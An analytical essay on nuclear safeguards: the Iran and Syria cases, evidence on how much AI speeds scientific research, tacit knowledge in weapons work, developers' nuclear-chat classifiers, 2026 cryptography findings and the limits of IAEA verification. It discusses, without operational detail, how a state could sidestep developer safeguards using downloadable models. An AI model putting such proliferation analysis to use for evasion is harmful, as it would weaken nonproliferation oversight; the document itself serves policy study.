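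Whoever is right about that, the case tests whether one layer of safeguards can replace another. Accountancy continued for four years after the loss of the protocol, but nothing has yet made up for the loss of accountancy.

### A breach with slow consequences

The Board has been slow to act on what it did know. Its rules oblige it to report a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, says the Board put this off at successive meetings from June 2025 to June 2026 to give Iran time to change course. In September 2026 the four governments proposed a resolution to make the report. They said that waiting had resulted in a quarter in which Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

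The consequences of exposure, C in the first section's sketch, were enormous for Iran, but they came as air strikes and not through the Board. Because of the strikes, the agency also lost most of what it knew about Iran's program. A government that watched this might conclude that exposure is dangerous, as deterrence requires, but it might equally conclude that a declared stock of uranium makes a good target.

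### Syria, 2007 to 2026

A second case came to a close in the same months. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The following April, American intelligence officials told reporters that it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help and close to starting up, according to a photograph caption in *What the IAEA's latest findings reveal about Assad's secret nuclear program* (Malvisi, 2026). The reactor would have made plutonium, so this was not an enrichment case, but it is one of the few secret programmes whose history inspectors have been able to trace almost to the end.

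Bashar al-Assad's government had reported none of it. In 2011 the Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, but the inquiry then stalled for more than a decade. The agency had firmly assessed what the building was, but had too little access to prove it or to trace the rest of the programme. It began to gain access to three related sites in 2024, according to the European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Syria* (2025). Assad fell from power in December of that year.

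The new government cooperated with inspectors, who visited two sites in August 2026. Associated Press' *UN watchdog excavates suspected Syrian nuclear site as Damascus pledges safeguards* (2026) reported that they had started digging at one of them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* reports that the Syrian authorities pointed out the second site, whose location the agency has not disclosed.

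On 1 September the agency told member states it could now establish that Syria's former government had failed to report nuclear material, the reactor, a plant that made its fuel, and a place that stored the fuel, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) adds that Syria gave inspectors information about a new site with large quantities of uranium and access to it. That material is now under safeguards. A few days later the Board voted to end the inquiry, as Al-Monitor's *UN watchdog formally ends probe into Assad-era nuclear sites* (2026) reported.

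States' intelligence found the Syrian reactor, a sizeable building that, according to the European Union, resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Intelligence apparently did not lead the agency to the uranium store, or if some government knew of the store, the agency could not act on it. Inspectors reached it about 19 years after the bombing, when a Syrian official was willing to show them where to go. A uranium store has no distinctive shape, but inspectors don't need one to account for the material once somebody lets them in.

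This success has limited significance because it depended on a revolution. The agency could not have brought one about, and it cannot count on governments falling in time to be useful. The inquiry also came long after it could have affected the programme, which Israeli aircraft had already ended. It is useful mainly because it revealed a gap in the record of known cases. A store that held large quantities of uranium was missing from that record until 2026, even though the agency had been asking about the country since 2008.

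The account is still incomplete. In *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), Britain supported taking Syria off the Board's regular agenda but asked for further reports, including on where the uranium came from. Britain and the European Union both want Syria to adopt the Additional Protocol, which it still lacks. At the same meeting, Farrey delivered the four powers' statement on Iran and expressed hope that Iran would follow the example the Board had seen "elsewhere" that week.

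## What AI has changed in scientific research, and what it has not

Withdrawn consent, hidden sites and air strikes have weakened safeguards in recent years, and AI has played no visible part. AI could weaken them too if it made enrichment research much faster. It has sped up some kinds of scientific work enormously and others hardly at all, so its effect would depend largely on what enrichment research involves. No laboratory publishes measurements of how much AI speeds up this research, and none should, so the evidence here comes from physics, software, biology and cryptography.

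### Calculation and coding

The clearest measurement of how well AI can calculate comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists and gave them, without hints, to five AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and run code. The answers had to be impossible to look up or guess, so many contributors changed the conditions of a calculation they had already published. A leading expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and a physicist from a neighbouring speciality would need considerably longer.

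The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, for an average of under $3 each. The team first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Each agent attempted the set only once, so luck affected the scores, though probably not by much. An agent with a true success rate of 90 per cent would score 49 or better in only about one of every thirty attempts at the set.

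Cutting off web access made little difference. Astra still solved 46 problems, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They also tested two models that anyone can download and run privately. With web access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Both scores are well below those of the leading models, but they would have been remarkable for any model a year or two ago.

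Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher applies known techniques to a new case. Before reaching such a calculation, a researcher needs a theory, a good question about it and a way to make that question calculable. In the team's experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier problem when the first one proves too hard, and they tend to propose new problems that physicists find dull. The team says it cannot quantify these impressions. Agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids, but had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics when the team wrote in October.

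Stricter marking also lowers the scores. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, gave five models 63 problems that asked them to derive published results and 43 that asked what would follow if the theoretical conditions changed. Without reference material, the models solved between 19 and 74 per cent of the second group. Tools helped four of the five models, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. Zhang and colleagues mark the parts of a solution, while Chandra and colleagues mark only the final number, which can be right even if the argument has gaps. An engineer might be content with the number, but the gaps would matter when something failed and nobody understood why.

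### When the experiments are software too

AI should help most with AI research, because almost every experiment in that field is a computer program. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

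The estimate deserves more weight than staff surveys about how much AI helps, which are the usual kind of evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of its employees provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Measures of output can also mislead. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a company can write much more code without speeding up its research by nearly as much. He says this is his own opinion and that colleagues disagree.

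Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, got a much less favourable result in the same month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own staff and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the findings that mattered. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

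The two results are compatible because METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, while Epoch's tasks were mostly open-ended. AI is now extremely good at work whose results people can check quickly, and less reliable when the results are hard to judge. Enrichment research would include both kinds of work, in proportions that are not publicly known.

### The laboratory and the workshop

Scientists who work with physical things report smaller gains. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half the scientists surveyed used AI every day. Those surveyed reported saving an average of almost seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

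About 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research over the past two years, such as running physical experiments and collecting data. About 41 per cent had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25 per cent had a shorter one. Checking AI outputs also uses up part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Checking time varies greatly by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but somebody has to make a new protein and test it in a living system.

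METR's objection to staff surveys also applies to this one, and Google, which led the study, sells AI. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. These biases would probably inflate the reported savings, so they give no reason to think the laboratory bottleneck is smaller than it looks.

Usage records are less prone to wishful thinking. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The study, by OpenAI and its academic collaborators, shows only what people ask of a chatbot, but it suggests that much of the everyday gain comes from help with reading and writing. In an accompanying survey, 98 per cent of the scientists who responded expected AI to speed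 up discovery in their field.

Engineers have a simple formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster, known as Amdahl's law. If calculation, design and coding take a share s of a project's time, and AI makes that part k times faster, the whole project gets faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

If AI makes half of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did that half instantly, the project would still go only twice as fast. To cut an eight-year project to three years this way, at least five of the eight years would have to be work that AI could do.

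The formula leaves out the possibility that better calculation reduces the amount of testing, which could matter more than the time saved on calculation. Drug research gives an example. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14 of them. The task used to take a specialist weeks or months for each target. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked, so a laboratory could find a good one after a handful of tests. It still had to run those tests, because nobody could tell beforehand which designs would fail.

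Having more ideas helps less where tests are slow or expensive. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly index of AI progress, found that experimental validation was still costly and slow, and that the clearest breakthroughs came in fields with plenty of data. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. According to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), researchers with abundant ideas have to choose which are worth the money, even before anything reaches a laboratory. A government with a hundred promising designs and one workshop would have the same problem, and secrecy would make it harder to get a second workshop.

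AI may soon do more of the physical work as well. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (August 2026) announced a shared specification that lets AI agents run laboratory and manufacturing instruments, such as microscopes and robotic arms. The company says this cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The release was an early preview for a first group of partners. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still fairly limited, mostly to some kinds of chemistry, and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

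All of this concerns laboratories. There is even less evidence about AI's effect on building and running an industrial plant. We can't assume that the gains in theoretical physics will carry over to this physical work, or that the work will always go at its present speed.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of what a laboratory knows is not in its documents, and scholars of nuclear weapons disagree about how much protection this gives. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, makes the classic case that the protection is substantial. They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that design depends on judgement, which people acquire over years of practice and pass on in person. If practice stopped and nobody trained successors, part of the skill would disappear even if every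 document survived. A later generation could recover it, but would have to reinvent some of it. As further evidence, they noted that later weapons programmes often took longer than the American original, although their scientists knew that a bomb was possible.

Allison and Herzog expect AI to compress tacit knowledge, so that a less experienced team could do what used to require a veteran one. Language models have absorbed vast amounts of scientific and technical writing and, unlike a manual, can answer follow-up questions. In the worst case, they think, leading systems might rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. They also point out that this could happen without anyone intending it, because companies train general-purpose models to be good at all of science for commercial reasons, and the models become competent in sensitive subjects as a result.

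The tests in theoretical physics support them on one point. One of Chandra and colleagues' problems took its contributor about a day, although he had helped write the paper it was based on. The team estimates that before modern agents, only a few experts had both the physics knowledge and the numerical skill to solve it, and that they would have needed several days. The best agent can now get a difficult calculation to converge without help, a skill that physicists pick up from colleagues and seldom write down in full.

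Two weaker agents failed at the same problem by applying formulas from the published paper to a case where they did not hold, an error that would have been obvious to an expert. MacKenzie and Spinardi would predict roughly this kind of error from somebody who has the documents without the judgement. But the stronger agent did not make the mistake, and a year earlier perhaps every agent would have.

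Little of the skill needed to work with physical equipment is in the text that AI models learn from. An experienced technician, for example, may hear that a machine is about to fail without being able to explain how. No published test shows AI supplying this kind of skill. Agents that operate instruments could in time gain experience of their own, but like a technician, they would need the instruments and many hours of running them.

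MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is also about weapon design and applies poorly to enrichment. Kemp found that many countries had developed centrifuges with small teams and no foreign help, so their engineers must have acquired the tacit knowledge they needed fairly quickly. AI would save such a country time on something it could have learned anyway. It would make a larger difference to a country that lacks skilled engineers. But the exceptions Kemp found were countries whose politics and bureaucracy ruined their programmes, and a capable adviser does not fix those problems.

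AI could also slow the loss of skill in countries that already have it. Anthropic says that if it expands its work with the US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, Claude could draw on fifty years of the department's research and find patterns in old data that people had missed. If so, lapsed skills would be easier to recover from the files, and neglect would be less likely to cause what MacKenzie and Spinardi call "uninvention".

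### From access to a working programme

Even if AI taught every skill perfectly, a government would still have to put those skills to use. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages and argues that most attempts stall at one of the later ones. The last column of the table applies his scheme to AI-accelerated research.

| Stage | What happens | What gets in the way, according to Montgomery | What AI might change |
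|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, cyber security, regulation, sabotage | Access to AI is already easy almost everywhere |
| Adoption | They put it to use | Tacit knowledge, complexity, weak industry, unsuitable organisations | Calculation and advice get easier, workshop skill much less so |
| Integration | They rebuild existing systems around it | Bad governance, weak motivation, the difficulty of reorganising a large programme | No good evidence yet |
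| Stabilization | Other governments act to contain or reverse the spread | Norms, arms control, confidence-building | Analysts get better tools as well |

Enthusiasts for new technology tend to forget the integration stage. A weapons programme is a large organisation with factories, rival departments and suppliers that all depend on one another. Montgomery thinks a programme committed to one way of making bomb material may struggle to switch to another. He cites research showing that personal dictatorships pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly. Other countries, including Japan, Sweden and West Germany, explored the idea of a bomb but went no further, mainly because they saw no clear reason to.

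Montgomery expects the net effect of new technologies to be small in the long run. When a technology makes proliferation easier, other governments react, as they did by tightening export controls after Iraq and the Khan network. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this sort of balance "quasi-homeostasis". To Montgomery, AI seemed at first glance to favour those trying to detect secret programmes, but he doubted that off-the-shelf systems would be much use and warned that people may not trust results they cannot explain.

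Allison and Herzog answer that AI is unlike the technologies in Montgomery's examples. Those were mostly hardware that few people had seen, whereas millions of people use AI at work, so any government will have citizens who are good at it. They compare these citizens to the Ukrainian hobbyists who raced drones before the war and became the core of the country's military drone operations. AI also changes much faster than a centrifuge design did, and it can supply some of the expertise its users lack.

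This answer works well for adopting AI, but less well for adopting what AI helped to design. A government would have to go through the stages of adoption twice, first for the AI and then for the new enrichment method. The first round is easy, as Allison and Herzog say. In the second, the government would face the same obstacles that held up Iran and Libya, except for a lack of calculations or advice. Even in Allison and Herzog's own simulation, AI can help only so much, because better design does not remove the limits set by material and physics.

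Montgomery's optimism also has a weak point. His main example is the Khan network, whose customers depended on foreign suppliers, but AI might give a government enough confidence in its own engineers to do without such suppliers.

### What the developers' safeguards cover

AI companies have taken some precautions. In April 2024 Anthropic formed a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, at a level of secrecy that let its engineers see it. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic,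 DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

Neither side could show the other its real data, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*). It caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. Those percentages imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were worrying and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless prompts would still have had about one chance in eleven of making no errors on 80 of them. In real use nearly all conversations are innocent, so even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false.

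The classifier did produce false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East, but a second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, cleared them. It also caught Anthropic staff who were testing the system without knowing about the classifier, which is a better sign that it works than the artificial test. Anthropic planned to share its method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

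The classifier has to separate weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy, but enrichment is used for both energy and weapons. The list of warning signs is not public, for good reason, so outsiders cannot know how the classifier handles enrichment.

The industry's wider work on nuclear risks mostly concerns terrorists and other criminals. In 2025, the Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute, held workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts, limited to theft of nuclear material and sabotage of nuclear facilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explains that this limit avoided subjects that would have required classified information. It concludes that AI may speed up existing threats to nuclear facilities more than it creates new ones, and that physical barriers remain a substantial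 protection.

Lackner and Kara (2025) reach similar conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, written for the Vienna Center. They conclude that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond non-state groups, which would have to steal the material for even a crude device. They expect most of the responsibility to fall on the people who guard nuclear sites, partly because malicious users can easily disable the safeguards in models with downloadable weights.

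Both conclusions are reasonable for the cases they cover, but they offer no reassurance about states. A terrorist group has to steal its nuclear material because it cannot make any, whereas a state with an enrichment programme can make its own. A state also has its own scientists, who need less help from a chatbot than novices do and would know how to check its answers. It can run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no developer sees the questions. Some governments can train their own models or, as the United States has done, invite a leading company into their national laboratories.

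Developers' safeguards may still help against a state whose scientists rely on foreign commercial models, which remain better than the downloadable ones. A government that used one of these commercial models for secret work would leave a record of its questions with a foreign company. But the published tests of the classifier do not show whether it can detect a careful state, and Anthropic does not claim that it can.

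### The cryptography findings of late 2026

The closest precedent for AI producing sensitive results in a security field is in cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A computer checked the proofs step by step.

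A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the attack within days. The panel found that the attack does not break the two main American standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures, but expects the attack to improve. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new codes. On 3 December the American standards agency, NIST, said it remained confident in its standards.

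The companies had also found weaknesses they did not publish. Britain's cyber security agency said these concerned cryptography now in use and were separate from the lattice results, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies reported them to the US government, and officials urged a faster switch to newer codes but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, the two companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and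 were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Private companies reached results that a government wanted to control before it had any rules for them, and officials depended on the companies to tell them. The Energy Department could classify a company's SILEX research in 2001 because the Atomic Energy Act covers enrichment, whereas in cryptography the government apparently had to ask for cooperation. An American company whose model produced a sensitive result about enrichment would face stricter legal limits than the cryptography companies did, but the Act does not apply to companies in other countries.

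Others may also have been able to make these findings. In early November, Google DeepMind had announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older form of the widely used RSA code within weeks. Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose discoveries carefully but not slow their work, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

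Enrichment differs from cryptography in how quickly a new result can be used. A weakness in a cryptographic scheme is mathematical, so a computer can check it, and anyone with the right machine can exploit it as soon as they know it. (The lattice attack needs a quantum computer, which gives the world some time.) A result about enrichment would still require building and testing equipment, so outsiders would have longer to react than cryptographers did.

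However, cryptographers already had newer codes and organisations were switching to them, so officials only had to tell people to hurry. Officials could also discuss the problem in public within days, because the lattice results were published and independent experts could examine them. By contrast, officials could hardly publish a sensitive result about enrichment, and the inspectors who would have to look for signs of its use might be among the last to hear of it.

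## How faster research would strain IAEA verification

A plant that enriched uranium by a new method would still come under IAEA safeguards, and hiding it would be as much a breach as hiding the plants Iraq had in 1991. *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Goodman and Stern, 2023) explains that the states negotiating the standard agreement described its duties in functional terms, which fit any variant of the nuclear fuel cycle. The difficulty would be with the lists, inspection methods and committee procedures used to apply the agreement. States have been slow to change these even when enrichment technology was changing slowly.

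### Lists of known equipment

Governments that export nuclear equipment keep a common list of it, whose first version is dated 3 September 1974. Selling a listed item "triggers" safeguards, meaning that the exporter may supply it only if the material the buyer processes with it will be under an IAEA agreement. Governments later had to clarify the list's definitions as technology developed, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed soon after the first version, published a slightly broader list in 1978. When inspectors found how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had imported, the group added separate rules for dual-use goods, which it had revised 11 times by 2023.

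The Additional Protocol has two lists of its own. The first names 15 activities, mostly kinds of manufacturing, and a state must report each year where they take place and on what scale. The second names equipment and materials whose export a state must report every quarter. Agency analysts compare the seller's report with the buyer's and with open trade data. Goodman and Stern, two American specialists, note that a seller's report may be one of the agency's few sources of information about a buyer that has no protocol. In some cases the dates in such records have contradicted what the agency had been told.

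These reporting rules cover only equipment that is already on the lists. Equipment for an unfamiliar enrichment method might match no entry, and the agency would then get no routine report of its manufacture or export until states amended the lists.

Lists can include a technology before it is in use if their drafters know it is being developed. The Additional Protocol has covered laser enrichment systems since 1997, long before any commercial plant, because its drafters already knew about the research. A method that went from idea to working plant in a few years would give drafters much less notice.

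The protocol's requirement to describe fuel-cycle research does not depend on a list. It covers work that the state funds or controls and, for enrichment and reprocessing, private research too. A government that followed the rules would therefore report work on a new enrichment method while it was still in the laboratory. But *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), the record of a panel of safeguards specialists, says that the duty stops at the border. It does not cover collaborations that pass technology to other countries. The European Commission's research centre has studied scientific publications to see what it can learn about such collaborations. A rule based on where research happens also works better for a laboratory than for a team whose AI agents run on rented computers abroad.

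### An amendment rule that nobody has used

During the 1996 negotiations, most states agreed that the lists would need updating from time to time, but they disagreed about who should decide. Some proposals gave every state with a protocol a role, which critics feared would make changes too cumbersome. Belgium suggested the compromise that became part of Article 16. Under it, the Board can amend either list on the advice of an expert working group open to any member state, and the change takes effect in every protocol four months later.

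Nobody has used this rule, as far as the published record shows. Mayhew (2023), of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, noted that it was still unused 25 years after the Board approved the protocol, and in mid-2023 Goodman and Stern wrote that nobody had made a formal proposal under it. The protocol's drafters took their export list from the suppliers' list of the mid-1990s to avoid negotiating a new one. By 2019 the suppliers had revised their own list a dozen times and made at least ten additions that the protocol still lacks.

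Only two of those ten additions concern enrichment plants, and the suppliers made them in 2007 and 2013. The gap has probably done little harm to the detection of enrichment so far, but it is evidence of how long states can leave a known gap open even when they have a simple procedure for closing it.

There has been one attempt to review the lists. In 2005 the Board set up a committee to look for ways to strengthen safeguards. The following year the agency's staff told the committee that a review would be useful and suggested a working group to do it, but the committee could not agree on any recommendation. Sevini and colleagues treat this as an example of how not to review the lists, because a technical exercise became a political one. They also suspect that some states fear having to change their own laws, and they note that agency staff and member states would each prefer the other to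 act first.

Before the protocol, the agency had a voluntary scheme for reporting exports, and its list kept pace with the suppliers' list much better.

| Change | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency proposes compulsory export reporting, Board accepts a voluntary scheme | February 1992 | February 1993 | 12 months |
| Voluntary list catches up with a change by the suppliers | April 1994 | December 1994 | 8 months |
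| Voluntary list catches up with another change | October 1995 | March 1996 | 5 months |
| Board sets up a committee to draft the protocol, then approves the text | June 1996 | May 1997 | 11 months |
| Protocol's export list catches up with the suppliers' later additions | 1997 | Not by mid-2023 | More than 26 years |

The Board could probably update the voluntary list within months because it was not binding. (By 2022, 35 states and the European Union had joined the scheme, but few were sending reports.) Once reporting was compulsory, each addition imposed a new duty on some state's industry.

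The table also shows that states can move fast under pressure. The Board created the drafting committee on 14 June 1996, and by 2 July representatives of 61 states were going through the text article by article, according to the IAEA's record. But this followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program and five years of preparation. Faster research might force states to write new rules before they had a draft to work from or a scandal to push them to act.

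### Learning to inspect a new kind of plant

Inspectors also need a tested way of checking a new kind of plant. The agency's regular budget pays for inspections, but developing new methods depends heavily on voluntary contributions from governments and other partners, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the safeguards department's request for outside help. The regular budget is at zero nominal growth despite rising demand, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. The department updates its detailed development plans every two years.

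The department's request lists 17 capabilities for which it most needs support. One is safeguarding enrichment plants more effectively and efficiently, and inspectors have been visiting such plants for decades. Others concern small reactors and reactors on ships, which the industry has been announcing for years. The ability to keep track of emerging technologies is in the department's full list but not among the 17. That may only be because tracking them takes few resources, since the ranking reflects where the department needs outside help. Still, the priorities lean towards technologies that are already known.

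Environmental sampling gives some idea of how quickly IAEA verification changes. The Board approved it about four years after its first use in Iraq.

AI might shorten some of this work. A US National Academies webinar announced for October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, was to discuss whether AI could help specialists plan safeguards and compare designs before a plant is built, for instance by using a digital copy of it. This would help most with plants whose designers cooperate, because inspectors would have no design to copy for a hidden plant.

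### Less time after the warning

After a secret plant is discovered, governments still have to agree on what to do. Natanz became public in August 2002, the Security Council passed its first resolution on Iran's programme in 2006, and the main plant started operating early in 2007. Diplomacy took up most of the time that Iran's slow construction allowed. If construction after the discovery had taken half as long, the plant would have been running by late 2004, well before the Council acted.

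The comparison is rough because Iran suspended enrichment work during part of the negotiations, so diplomacy caused some of the delay. But a government that expected to finish within months would have less reason to agree to a pause.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has not become any faster, as its delay in reporting Iran's 2025 breach to the Security Council showed. AI tools for analysts would not have shortened that delay much, because its causes were political. Earlier warning gives slow governments more time, but faster research could cancel out the time gained from the agency's better tools.

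### More honest research to sort through

The IAEA already has a heavy workload. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, Xinhua reported from the opening of the agency's safeguards symposium.

Much of the research that could help an enrichment programme also has ordinary uses, so a scientific paper or equipment order helps an analyst only if it stands out from what other laboratories are doing. If AI lets many more laboratories do advanced work, fewer papers and orders will stand out, and the same number of analysts will have to go through more of them before deciding which to raise with the government concerned.

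Some early clues may also lose their value. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021), the record of a meeting organised by American national laboratories, suggested that AI could search texts for early signs of a weapons programme, such as a country acquiring certain kinds of expertise. This clue depends on the expertise being rare, so it would be much weaker if engineers everywhere could get the same knowledge from an AI model for ordinary work. The revival of laser enrichment in the United States may have a similar effect on a smaller scale, since more companies will have legitimate reasons to work on it.

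No one has measured these effects. This is an inference from how analysts work, and AI also helps them read more, so it could make verification harder or easier overall.

### What the agency has said about AI

The IAEA has acknowledged the problem in general terms. In January 2025 its safeguards department invited 30 outside experts to a three-day workshop in Vienna. In their introduction to the workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, two IAEA directors, Kory Sylvester and Stephane Baude, wrote that "AI advances may also change the proliferation landscape" and that the department had to keep up with anything that could undermine safeguards. The report adds that AI may be used in producing nuclear material, including in enrichment, and that preventing misuse would require policymakers and industry to work together.

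A year later, in its request for outside help, the department grouped AI with additive manufacturing (3D printing) as examples of "disruptive, proliferation enabling technologies" whose risks it wants to identify and reduce. In the same document, it launched SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI in its own work. Neither document gives a probability or date for the danger. Both express the concerns of people who would know where the system is weak, but they do not report that AI has helped anyone enrich uranium.

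The agency held its latest safeguards symposium from 9 to 12 November 2026. In a news release for the opening, it listed rapid technological progress, geopolitical shifts and unprecedented risks to field staff among the changes since the previous symposium in 2022. Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, told the opening session that these changes were "testing our resilience and challenging us to be more innovative". He also pointed to closer work with industry on designing plants that are easier to inspect.

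The workshop report itself shows how quickly such assessments become outdated. One of its general findings was that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data". Less than two years later, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The participants had at least partly foreseen this difficulty, warning that the pace of change could quickly make rules for governing AI obsolete.

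### Tools that already help inspectors

The clearest published gain comes from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, which works alongside the IAEA. Its inspectors in Luxembourg review footage from cameras in nuclear installations. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a new AI tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. In one example, the tool cut the number of events for close review over six months from 700 to 11.

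The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, developed the tool and says that it still finds everything that matters. Its announcement reports how much work the tool saves but gives no figure for missed events. According to the announcement, the first training was quick and used little data, and a long period of testing with the inspectors followed. Faster AI development would shorten the training more than the testing, because the inspectors have to trust the result.

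Looking for undeclared work is harder. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's workshop report *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, the IAEA uses AI to analyse satellite images and scientific publications when it checks whether a state's declaration is complete, and AI helps analysts find and rank useful open-source information. In *The Nonproliferation Review*, the researcher Yanliang Pan has examined the use of machine learning to track nuclear and missile programmes from open sources.

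AI tools for detecting secret enrichment have few examples to learn from. A camera in a fuel store records thousands of routine movements, whereas only a handful of secret enrichment plants have ever been discovered. Drawing on a 2021 workshop, Borders and colleagues warned that systems trained on data alone, without specialists' knowledge built in, would lead to "spectacular failures in the wild", and that a single wrong conclusion could do enormous damage. AI models have improved greatly since then, but the number of known secret plants has hardly grown. The workshop's conclusion was still optimistic, because an imperfect system can be useful to an analyst.

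The agency's own rules and computer systems also limit its use of AI. It holds some of its information on a secure network with no outside connection, so analysts cannot send it to the best commercial models. They need models that can run inside the agency, and the physics tests in the last section suggest that models anyone can download are well behind the best ones. The workshop report also says that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. That rule is practical as well as principled, because a government accused of cheating will ask for the evidence, and the Board would struggle to act on output that nobody could explain.

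### Forged images and documents

AI can also produce false evidence. The workshop participants warned that it makes disinformation possible on an unprecedented scale, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists manipulated satellite images among the risks to safeguards.

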